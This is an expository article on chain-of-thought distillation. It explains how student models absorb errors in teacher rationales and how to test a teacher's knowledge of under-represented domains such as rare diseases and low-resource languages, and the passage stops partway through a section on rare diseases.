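# Unverified teacher rationales in chain-of-thought distillation, and their errors in under-represented domains

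## What chain-of-thought distillation is and where unchecked errors enter

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small language model on reasoning written by a larger one. The larger model, the teacher, answers a set of questions in steps, and developers train the smaller model, the student, to reproduce both the steps and the answers. The reasoning before an answer is a rationale, which many papers call a trace or a chain. A step is a sentence or other unit of the rationale that a reader could judge right or wrong on its own.

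Teams distill models mostly to save money. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that serving a single model with 175 billion parameters takes at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory, which most product teams cannot afford. A student with one or two billion parameters fits on a single graphics card. The saving is worthwhile only if the teacher's rationales are worth copying, and often nobody reads them before they become training data.

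### The procedure and its loss

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, divide the procedure into two stages. In the first, the teacher receives questions and writes a rationale and an answer for each. Where a question has a gold answer, meaning a reference answer that everyone takes as correct, developers usually discard the rationales that end somewhere else; this rule is an answer filter. In the second stage they fine-tune the student, which means that they continue the training of an existing model on the new records. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

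$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\hat r,\hat y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log P_S(\hat r,\hat y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training records, $x$ is a question, and $\hat r$ and $\hat y$ are the teacher's rationale and answer. The hats mark text that the teacher produced. $P_S(\hat r,\hat y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student $S$ assigns to that rationale and answer, given the question. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is negative or zero, and the minus sign turns the sum into a nonnegative penalty.

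Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If $z_1,\dots,z_T$ are the tokens of the rationale followed by those of the answer, the penalty for one record is

$$-\log P_S(\hat r,\hat y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_S(z_t \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

The student predicts each token from the question and the teacher's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the student hardest toward tokens to which it gave a low probability, including those in false statements that contradict what it already had right.

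The formula has no term for whether the text is true. It weights every token equally, and the answer may take up only two or three tokens in a record of thousands, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the rationale, which an answer key does not check.

In classical distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens. Chain-of-thought distillation mostly uses the written text alone, and Kajitsuka and colleagues give two reasons for this. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their distributions can't be matched token by token. Without the probabilities, the training data doesn't show whether the teacher was guessing or certain.

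### Origins

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large models solve more multi-step problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The gain appeared only in models with tens of billions of parameters; smaller ones mostly produced illogical chains of reasoning. Several groups then asked whether small models could get the same gain through training, and four of their papers appeared at the July 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

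In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the teacher. Their largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 5 percent on MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic problems, with step-by-step prompting and 33 percent after distillation. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2023) showed the teacher the gold answer while it wrote its rationales. Their 11-billion-parameter student rose from 8 to 22 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

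Hsieh and colleagues changed the loss so that the student learns two separate tasks, predicting the answer and writing the rationale. The total is the answer loss plus a weighted rationale loss. At inference, the student can give the answer without writing a rationale. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) sampled 30 rationales for each question, and in one setting the questions had no gold answers.

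These experiments were small by later standards. Magister and colleagues trained on 5,337 rationales for GSM8K. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six student models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that they were trained on about 800,000 records.

### One question, from prompt to training record

Magister and colleagues illustrate a record with a problem from Wei's paper. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each; how many does he have now? In Ho and colleagues' template, the prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The teacher then writes that Roger had 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. A second prompt, "Therefore, the answer is", produces the answer, 11. A script then assembles the record, with the question as input and the rationale, a separator,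 the answer and an end marker as output. The record does not show how many other attempts at the same question ended in a different number.

Error can get into this record at four places. The tennis-ball variants below are constructed, but each corresponds to something developers do.

The question itself may be flawed. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes pipelines in which the teacher writes the prompts, the reasoning and the answers, and calls them standard. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, include one such method in their benchmark. The teacher sees seed questions, invents parallel ones by changing the numbers or the subjects, and solves them. Because the questions are new, no outside answer key exists for them. Suppose an invented version has Roger buying 2 cans of tennis balls but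 leaves out how many balls a can holds, so the question can't be answered. A teacher trained on many similar problems may well assume 3 and answer 11, and the student then learns to make up missing numbers.

The teacher can give a wrong answer even when the question is sound. For example, it might add every number in the question, 5 + 2 + 3, and write 10. An answer filter removes the record if the gold answer is available. Otherwise the record goes into training, as it could in the unlabelled setting of Li and colleagues. In 2022 this was a serious problem even in easy arithmetic, since the teacher that Ho and colleagues used solved only about 40 percent of GSM8K. Good teachers now handle such arithmetic well, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a score of 97 percent on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. Wrong answers are now a concern mainly in subjects that the teacher's training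 data barely covered.

Errors also enter training in lucky rationales, which reach the gold answer through wrong or missing reasoning. For example, the teacher might write that 2 cans of 3 make 5, and that 5 + 5 = 11. The two errors cancel, so the answer matches the key and the student trains on two false sums. Ho and colleagues warned early on that a matching answer does not make the rationale correct, especially in multiple-choice questions, where a random guess among five options is right one time in five.

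Real cases are often less blatant than the cancelled sums. In a sample that Li and colleagues print, the teacher is told that a carpeted gym floor has more friction than an ice rink and asked which surface is rougher. Its rationale notes that smooth things are easier to slide on and reaches the correct answer, the carpet, but never mentions friction, the only fact given in the question. The same problem occurs in medicine, where more is at stake. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) documents medical rationales that contain false steps but end on the right option.

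The last way errors enter is through wording left over from how the rationale was generated. In answer-conditioned generation, a developer shows the teacher the gold answer, here 11, and asks for reasoning that reaches it (in answer-blind generation, the teacher does not see the gold answer). The rationale might begin, "Since the answer is 11, Roger must have bought 6 balls." This is true but useless as an example of how to solve the problem, because the student won't be given the answer when it is used. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that rationales generated this way tend to state the answer near the beginning.

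The teacher's prompt and generation settings also affect how the student writes. In samples from Li and colleagues, the teacher writes "Of the above answers" and the trained student writes "Of the above choices", phrasing that presumably comes from the worked examples in the prompt. It is harmless as long as the question lists the choices. Ho and colleagues capped rationales at 128 tokens, and only 44 percent of the teacher's rationales on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, were complete at that length. Students trained on the capped text typically stopped at around 128 tokens too.

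### Why the reasoning goes unchecked

Checking against a gold answer catches only one of these faults, the wrong answer. Someone who knows the subject has to read the text to find a flawed question or a false step, and knowing how the developer produced the text helps a reader recognise a leftover phrase. Developers have practical reasons to skip this reading.

One reason rationales go unchecked is cost. Ho and colleagues assumed that an annotator paid $20 an hour produces 30 question-and-answer pairs an hour, or about 67 cents each, and called this a low estimate. At the same rate, looking once at each of the 804,745 records behind the DeepSeek students would cost roughly $536,000. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the computing cost of creating those records at $10,000. Human review would actually cost more than this estimate, because the average record runs to more than 5,000 tokens, or several pages,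 and a specialist in a rare disease charges more than $20 an hour. DeepSeek used fixed rules, and for some records a second language model, to decide which answers were correct. It mentions human annotators for some outputs but gives no number.

Many questions also have no answer key. Lee and colleagues confine their study to fields such as maths and code, where a program can compare the final answer with a reference or run the code against tests. A treatment plan or a legal opinion can't be checked so simply. Fields with few experts also have few people who could write a key, which is one reason why versions of the method that need no labels, such as those of Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues, look attractive there.

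Errors are also hard to notice from the text itself, because language models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Li and colleagues saw many rationales that looked promising until the last few tokens, where the model gave a wrong answer, and cautioned that a coherent rationale can make users trust a system too much. Developers who skim a sample of training records can make the same mistake, and those who don't know the subject have little to judge by except fluency.

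### Under-represented domains

All of this matters most in under-represented domains, which are subjects, languages or populations with little relevant text in the teacher's training data. A medical example is ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency, an inherited metabolic disorder that doctors have described in only a handful of patients. A legal example might be the customary land law of Vanuatu, which differs from island to island and is largely unwritten. The Wolof language also qualifies, although millions of people speak it, because schools and newspapers in Senegal mostly use French.

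As the Wolof case shows, whether a domain is under-represented depends on how much text from it the teacher was trained on, not on its importance or the number of people it concerns. Some evidence supports this criterion. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 did worse on problems whose terms were rare in its training data. But outsiders can seldom measure how much text a domain has. Li and colleagues list their teacher's unknown training set among the limits of their study, and the training sets of most commercial models are also unknown. A practitioner can usually only suspect that a domain is under-represented and then test the teacher on it.

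Distillation data can also be lopsided. Maths and code make up three quarters of the records in *DeepSeek-R1*, while science and engineering account for about 10,000 records, or 1.3 percent. The maths questions are mainly in Chinese and English. The early experiments by Magister and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used only English.

Success in arithmetic is thus a weak guide to performance on questions about a rare disease. A small model already has the facts it needs for the tennis-ball problem, so the rationale mainly teaches an order of steps. Ho and colleagues suspected that small students can learn to reason because each task covers limited ground, and that this may fail where a task needs wide knowledge. Magister and colleagues found a similar problem on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general facts. Their text reports a gain, but according to their table,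 that figure came from using the human-written reasoning in the dataset. With the teacher's rationales, the student scored 67 percent, against 68 without any, which they attributed to its lack of factual knowledge.

In an under-represented domain, the rationale also has to supply facts that the teacher may not have. The teacher's mistakes are then likely to be more systematic than random, recurring whenever the same subject comes up instead of varying from one sample to the next.

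## How a student takes up errors from its teacher's rationales

The training loss does not measure whether a rationale's steps are true, so a student learns its teacher's false steps along with the true ones. The damage from a false step depends on whether the same error recurs in other rationales and whether the student has already learned the facts needed to reason correctly without the teacher.

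### What the loss does with a wrong step

At each position in the text, the student computes a score for every token it could write and converts the scores into probabilities. If the teacher wrote token $z$, training moves the score $s_k$ of each candidate token $k$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial\,(-\log p_z)}{\partial s_k}=\mathbf{1}[k=z]-p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the student's current probability for token $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[k=z]$ is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. The score of the teacher's token rises in proportion to $1-p_z$, and every other score falls in proportion to its probability.

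In the tennis-ball problem, a student might start with a probability of 0.95 for "6" and 0.01 for "5", the answer in the false sum "2 cans of 3 make 5". A rationale with the correct sum pushes the score of "6" up by only 0.05, because the student has little left to learn. A rationale with the false sum pushes the score of "5" up by 0.99 and that of "6" down by 0.95. At that point, one false rationale lowers the score of "6" about as much as nineteen correct ones raise it. The imbalance shrinks as "5" becomes more probable, but a few errors are enough to move a student away from the right answer.

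Training then continues on the rest of the rationale, with the false step as context. The student learns to follow "5" with a second false sum that gives 11, the gold answer. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* that rationales which don't support their answers lead students to connect the question directly to the answer. Such a student may later write a sound rationale and then a wrong answer, or a flawed rationale and then a correct answer.

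### Twenty errors in a hundred rationales

Suppose a developer has 100 teacher rationales about ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency, the rare metabolic disorder from the previous section. Each has a step that names the deficient enzyme's metabolic pathway, and 80 correctly name the pentose phosphate pathway. In one version of the data, the other 20 each name a different wrong pathway, while in a second version they all name glycolysis.

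If we treat each pathway as a single token, and $n_k$ rationales name pathway $k$, the student's loss at this step is $-\sum_k n_k \log q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability it gives to pathway $k$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the loss is lowest at $q_k = n_k/100$. A student that fits the data perfectly therefore reproduces the teacher's frequencies.

| | 20 different errors | The same error 20 times |
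|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct pathway | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong pathway | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Chance that one sampled answer is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that at least three of five sampled answers agree on the same wrong pathway | 0.02% | 5.8% |
| Lowest possible average loss at this step | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Random errors cancel in the sense that they split the probability among many wrong answers, but they don't disappear. With 20 errors in 100, a student that samples its answers is wrong one time in five, whether the errors are spread over many pathways or are all the same one. But many applications use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, so the outcome depends on whether any wrong pathway is more probable than the correct one. With 20 errors, the correct pathway is the most probable in both cases. With 60 errors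 spread evenly over 20 pathways, each wrong pathway has a probability of 0.03 against 0.40 for the correct one, so the student still gets it right. If all 60 errors are glycolysis, its probability is 0.60 and the student gives that wrong answer.

The example understates the effect of systematic error, because it assumes that the teacher usually gets the fact right. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 rationales concern common diseases, which the teacher knows, and the 20 about the rare disorder all contain the glycolysis error. The overall error rate is still 20 percent, but every rationale about the disorder is wrong, and only what the student learned before could counteract them. A dataset ten times larger would contain 200 copies of the error. More samples do help against random errors, and their cost is calculated in the section on how much synthetic data to add.

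### Random and systematic errors in trained models

This arithmetic needs testing because a neural network isn't a table of frequencies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. In one set of training texts, every wrong derivation had its own random error. In another, a single false rule for each type of problem produced all the errors. Both sets had the same number of wrong derivations. The largest models in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with the false rules.

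Krestnikov also measured how much of this advantage comes from splitting. The test compares the probability of the correct derivation with the total probability of every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct derivation 50 percent. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 59.0 percent against random errors, whereas a comparison with only the wrong derivation they had seen gave 77.6 percent. Most of the apparent preference for the truth therefore came from splitting, and the rest disappeared in smaller models trained on the same texts. Against the consistent rule, the figure was 48.8 percent, which is no preference. Where false derivations outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models gave the false one the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs.

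The result also held for text closer to factual claims. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example every "France" with "Japan", and mixed these paragraphs half and half with true ones, the models favoured the true version in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a derivation. Models trained with it still favoured the correct version in 55.6 percent of pairs, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this. These models also learned everything they knew from the contradictory texts, while a distillation student starts with knowledge from pretraining, which should protect it from errors where that knowledge is good.

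Pretrained models can learn consistent errors too. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) wanted to simulate school pupils' misconceptions for teacher training, so they generated examples of faulty reasoning that follow from particular misconceptions and trained models on them. The models became more accurate at producing the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to.

Teachers' errors often repeat in this way, even in simple arithmetic. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined models trained on synthetic grade-school problems and concluded that many of their mistakes were systematic rather than due to chance in sampling. Some could be detected in the model's internal state before it wrote its first step. Sampling such a model again would presumably reproduce many of the same mistakes.

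### Experiments that separate form from content

Several experiments found that damaged rationales make surprisingly good training data, which suggests that students either don't copy every false step or aren't harmed much by doing so.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small student models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with rationales from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1 percent when trained on answers alone, 67.2 with the rationale before the answer and 70.9 with the rationale after it. Shuffling the words of each rationale cut the score to 34.6 when the rationale came before the answer, but only to 69.6 when it came after.

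The rationale's position after the answer explains much of this. A student that answers first has already committed to an answer when it writes the rationale, so garbled reasoning can't mislead it. The rationale acts only as extra training signal, and for that purpose the order of the words turns out not to matter, though the choice of words does. Wadhwa and colleagues cut the rationales down to a few tokens. GPT-2 scored 71.3 percent when they chose the tokens by how strongly each influenced the predicted answer, and 63.8 percent, hardly better than with no rationale, when they used a word-similarity method. In their example, which asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the useful part of the rationale is presumably a word such as "strength". The experiment thus shows that grammar and logical order are dispensable when the rationale follows the answer, but it doesn't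 show that content is.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used much longer rationales, with frequent backtracking and self-checks. They took 4,618 correct maths rationales from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways and trained a 32-billion-parameter student on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they instead used an equal number of unaltered rationales whose answers were already wrong. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

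| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 56.7% |
| Correct rationales | 66.3% |
| Rationales with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a rationale matters far more than the content of its steps. But wrong answers still removed 3.2 of the 9.6 points gained from distillation, a third of the gain.

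The digit results also closely fit the splitting arithmetic. If 70 percent of the digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears about 37 percent of the time, including replacements that happen to be correct, and each of the nine wrong digits appears about 7 percent of the time. The student can recover the correct digit because no single wrong digit appears nearly as often. At 100 percent replacement, every digit is equally likely, so the student cannot recover the correct one and accuracy collapses. The experiment tested only random errors, not systematic ones such as replacing every 7 with a 3.

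Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, had GPT-4o write rationales in the style of a reasoning model, with phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". They also made a version that kept the style but ended in a wrong answer, and another with only the correct answer. On MATH-500, their 3-billion-parameter student scored 36.4 percent before training, 64.2 after training on the correct rationales, 48.2 after training on those with wrong endings, and 40.6 after training on answers alone. The rationales with wrong endings improved the score more than correct answers alone did, but produced only about two fifths of the gain from correct rationales. Lippmann and Yang note that the reasoning before the wrong ending was still correct, so they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning.

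Training on text with no relevant content harms the student. Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about film clips, using 900 examples with a short rationale after each answer. The model scored 30.3 percent before training, 36.3 percent after training on the answers alone and 38.3 percent with the rationales. Replacing the rationales with unrelated text of similar length lowered the score to 28.0 percent. Rationales also followed the answers in the shuffling experiment, which did little damage, probably because shuffled text keeps the relevant words.

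Students may also copy the form of a teacher's reasoning without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that teachers reason longer on problems that people find harder, with a correlation of 0.64. Distilled students mostly copied the length but lost its connection with difficulty. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, likewise attribute much of small models' gains on maths benchmarks to imitating the format.

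### How many wrong rationales a student can tolerate

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. The researchers sampled 16 rationales for each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained separate students on the 22,222 that reached correct answers and the 25,778 that reached wrong ones. Across four student models, training only on rationales with wrong answers produced 94.7 percent of the gain from training on those with correct answers. The students trained on wrong answers even improved on the problems in their own training set, where a 4-billion-parameter student gained 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for its counterpart trained on correct answers.

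Adding wrong rationales also helped when correct ones were scarce. A student trained on 512 correct rationales scored 20.4 percent, and adding 2,560 wrong ones raised this to 26.4 percent. The benefit shrank as the number of correct rationales grew. The additions also made the training set six times larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wrong rationales from the effect of more training.

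In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) controlled how wrong the rationales were and got a very different result. They asked a 27-billion-parameter teacher for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in fixed proportions with rationales that reached correct answers. Their 2-billion-parameter student solved 12 percent of MATH-500 before training.

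| Share of completely flawed rationales | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

When a quarter of the rationales were flawed, the student lost almost half the gain that correct rationales in the teacher's own style produced. Chandra and colleagues still describe the student as tolerant of moderate error, because it slightly beat a student trained on correct human-written solutions, which scored 17 percent. That comparison is generous because the style of human solutions is harder for small models to learn. When the teacher merely paraphrased those solutions, the score rose to 20 percent. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* describes a similar effect, in which polished answers from a strong model can train a small model worse than the small model's own plainer answers.

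The two studies are compatible, because a wrong final answer is weak evidence about the steps before it. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) had already noted that wrong-answer rationales can contain correct steps and that correct-answer rationales can contain wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues read ten rationales of each kind from their teacher. Six of the wrong-answer rationales had only minor problems, while four of the correct-answer ones were fundamentally flawed. This tiny sample suggests that sorting rationales by final answer produces two groups of fairly similar quality. The typical wrong rationale that Yu and colleagues show starts a long product at the wrong index but makes no other mistake, and they limit their conclusion to local errors of this kind.

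Correct rationales matter more in some tasks than in others. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, Chandra and colleagues' student models scored 34 to 38 percent after training on correct rationales and 16 to 21 percent after training on wrong ones.

### When the rationale has to supply the facts

Nearly all of these experiments used school and competition maths, or everyday knowledge, where the student already has most of the facts, so they don't establish that content hardly matters in general. Yu and colleagues trained students only on problems that the students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and the gains were about as large as with a random selection. This showed directly that the students were learning to organise what they already knew. Li, Cao and colleagues found that changing fewer than 5 percent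 of the student's parameters worked about as well as changing all of them, although earlier work had found such light training inadequate for tasks that demand a lot of knowledge.

Correct examples in a student's other training text can counteract its teacher's errors. If a few of the teacher's rationales contain false sums, for example, the student has also seen countless texts in which 2 times 3 is 6. But it may have seen no correct text about an obscure disorder or an unwritten land law, and then nothing counteracts a false statement about it.

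Research suggests that new facts are harder for a model to learn through fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts unknown to the model, using questions it had to answer from memory. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly.

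Even if the teacher is right about a rare domain, the student learns the form of its rationales sooner than the new facts in them. If a developer stops training early, the student may write like a specialist but know little more than before. Longer training teaches it more of the teacher's claims, including the false ones, and may also make it less reliable on things it used to know.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings on how training on new facts can harm a model's other answers. First, the model assigns a higher probability to names from the newly learned answers, even in unrelated contexts. Second, its responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses it learned for unfamiliar training examples. If those examples contained confident, invented detail about one rare disease, the student could be expected to produce similar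 detail about another.

One result weakens the idea that errors become harmful as soon as a task involves facts. When Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison with science questions as training data, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 36.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on wrong answers and 34.8 percent after training on correct ones. But the student had scored 16.0 percent before training, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so much of the gain must have come from learning to give an answer in the required form. Its average on maths benchmarks also rose from 19 to about 44 percent with either kind of science data, which again suggests that it learned form. None of these studies held the form fixed while varying the truth of facts that the student had not already learned. The closest real case is the audit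 of medical rationales in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, discussed in the section on auditing the student.

Some researchers have tried to change the loss so that the student takes up fewer errors. Xie and colleagues give each training record $i$ a weight that depends on its rationale loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ and its answer loss $\mathcal{L}_a$:

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\max(\mathcal{L}_r,\,\mathcal{L}_a)}{\tau}\right)$$

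The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Only the larger of the two losses affects the weight, so a record gets little weight if the student assigns a low probability to either its rationale or its answer. This change alone raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over five reasoning benchmarks from 44.3 to 49.4 percent. Another option is to replace $-\log p$ with $-p$, which removes the extra influence of improbable tokens. Yu and colleagues found that this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's maths score from 22.8 to 37.4 percent with short rationales but lowered it from 45.6 to 40.5 percent with very long ones.

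Both methods use the student's own probabilities as a proxy for quality. This is reasonable in familiar subjects, where an improbable statement is often a mistake. In an under-represented domain, a true fact that is new to the student is also improbable, so the weighting would suppress it. Meanwhile, a false statement repeated in 200 of the teacher's rationales soon becomes probable and keeps its weight.

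## Testing whether the teacher knows the domain

Before paying for thousands of rationales, a developer needs to estimate how often the teacher is wrong in the domain. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough for a rough estimate. The developer can also use them to check whether the errors are mostly random or mostly systematic.

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used a 540-billion-parameter model to label 1.4 million machine-written summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their source articles. To check that the model was a good choice of teacher, they tested it on five datasets that already had labels. It scored 84.9 on a scale where guessing gives 50, and the best earlier single model scored 83.0.

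Other pipelines have no gold set. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 9,225 maths and science problems without human annotators. GPT-5 wrote each problem and its answer, and they kept the problem only if GPT-5 and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, both accepted it. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on the data gained 4.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, so the procedure seems to work in fields that both models know well. But it can't catch errors that the two models share, and these are more likely in fields where both had little training data.

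### Building the test

The gold answers must come from a source other than the teacher. For rare diseases, they can come from curated databases. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, asked six models to list the genes and clinical features of 10,892 diseases and compared the lists with such databases. Statutes can supply the answers for written law, but customary law needs a local expert. For languages, *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) machine-translated 500 maths problems with known answers into 18 under-represented languages and had native speakers with degrees in maths or computer science correct the translations. The paper also reports wrong answers in the English original, so even an established gold set needs to be checked.

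The developer then groups the questions by how common their subjects are. Patient or speaker numbers are easy to find but can be misleading. Odia has about 35 million native speakers and Catalan about 4 million, yet Odia ranks three classes below Catalan on the scale of language resources that Hämmerl and colleagues use.

A better proxy is the number of documents that mention the subject of a question together with its answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that when the two occurred together fewer than five times, the count for either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. For ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency, a developer would count documents that name both the disorder and the pentose phosphate pathway. A public text collection is probably a fair substitute for the teacher's training data, because the counts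 for a set of trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five such collections.

Each group should get the same kinds of question, because a model may recall one kind of fact about a disease and not another. In the study by Groza and colleagues, the two commercial models recalled over 60 percent of the known genes. But for all six models, the median overlap between their lists of clinical features and the curated lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) was below 0.10. Two lists of 15 features with three in common would score 0.11. This strict measure somewhat understates the quality of the models' lists, since a diagnostic program ranked diseases nearly as well with them as with the curated ones.

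The questions should also resemble those in the planned training data. RareArena, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from published case reports, has two versions of the diagnostic task. GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 33.1 percent of cases when given only the information available before confirmatory tests, and in 64.2 percent when given complete information. A developer who tests the teacher on the easier version and then distills on the harder one will badly underestimate the error rate.

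The teacher now answers each question several times, say eight, with the prompt and sampling settings that will be used to generate the rationales. The prompt should leave out the gold answers, even if the developer plans to include them later, because the test measures whether the teacher can answer correctly without them.

The number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. If the teacher's accuracy is $p_1$ on common items and $p_2$ on rare ones, with $n$ questions in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is roughly

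$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If the teacher scores 80 percent on one group of questions and 60 percent on the other, the margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 12 points with 100 questions per group and 18 points with 50. The smaller test can only just distinguish the gap from chance, and neither test could confirm a gap of ten points. Sampling more answers per question doesn't solve this, because eight answers about one disease still test the teacher on only that disease.

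### Why errors should rise with rarity

The most direct reason a teacher makes errors in an under-represented domain is that it had fewer documents to learn from. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for thousands of trivia questions and found that the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25 percent to above 55 percent as the count went from 10 to 10,000.

Two checks suggest that models' errors on rare facts aren't simply due to those facts being harder. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with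 few, most of which the model had already got wrong.

The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents that the method marked as relevant, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some useful information. BLOOM is also an old model, though *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from popular to obscure subjects in GPT-4.

A teacher trained on little text about a subject still produces an answer, and that answer may well belong to a similar, better-documented subject. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri et al., 2025) describes a patient who had a heart attack related to pregnancy. GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth, and heart failure caused by pre-eclampsia. Both are heart complications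 of childbirth, but neither was correct. Such confusions are likely to be systematic, because the similar subject is the same every time.

Vocabulary is also weaker in languages with little text. In Hämmerl and colleagues' study, native speakers who corrected translated maths problems found generic words in place of technical terms, and terms from related languages. They revised 496 of the 500 problems in Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, but only 14 in Ukrainian. Odia, translated with a model tuned for that language pair, needed fewer than ten revisions, so a specialised model can sometimes make up for scarce text.

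According to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), current open reasoning models write nearly all their rationales in English and switch to the user's language only for the final response. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that much of the performance gap between languages arises because models misunderstand the question. If so, a teacher can misread a question in a low-resource language such as Wolof and then write an English rationale whose reasoning is flawless but answers a different question.

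### Rare diseases and local law

Reese and colleagues tested seven models on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases, prompting them with a standardised list of each patient's symptoms. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6 percent of cases. Exomiser, a conventional program that compares symptoms with a curated database, ranked it first in 35.5 percent using the same information. The three models specialised for medicine all did worse than the general ones. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) also reports low accuracy on real hospital notes from 145 patients.

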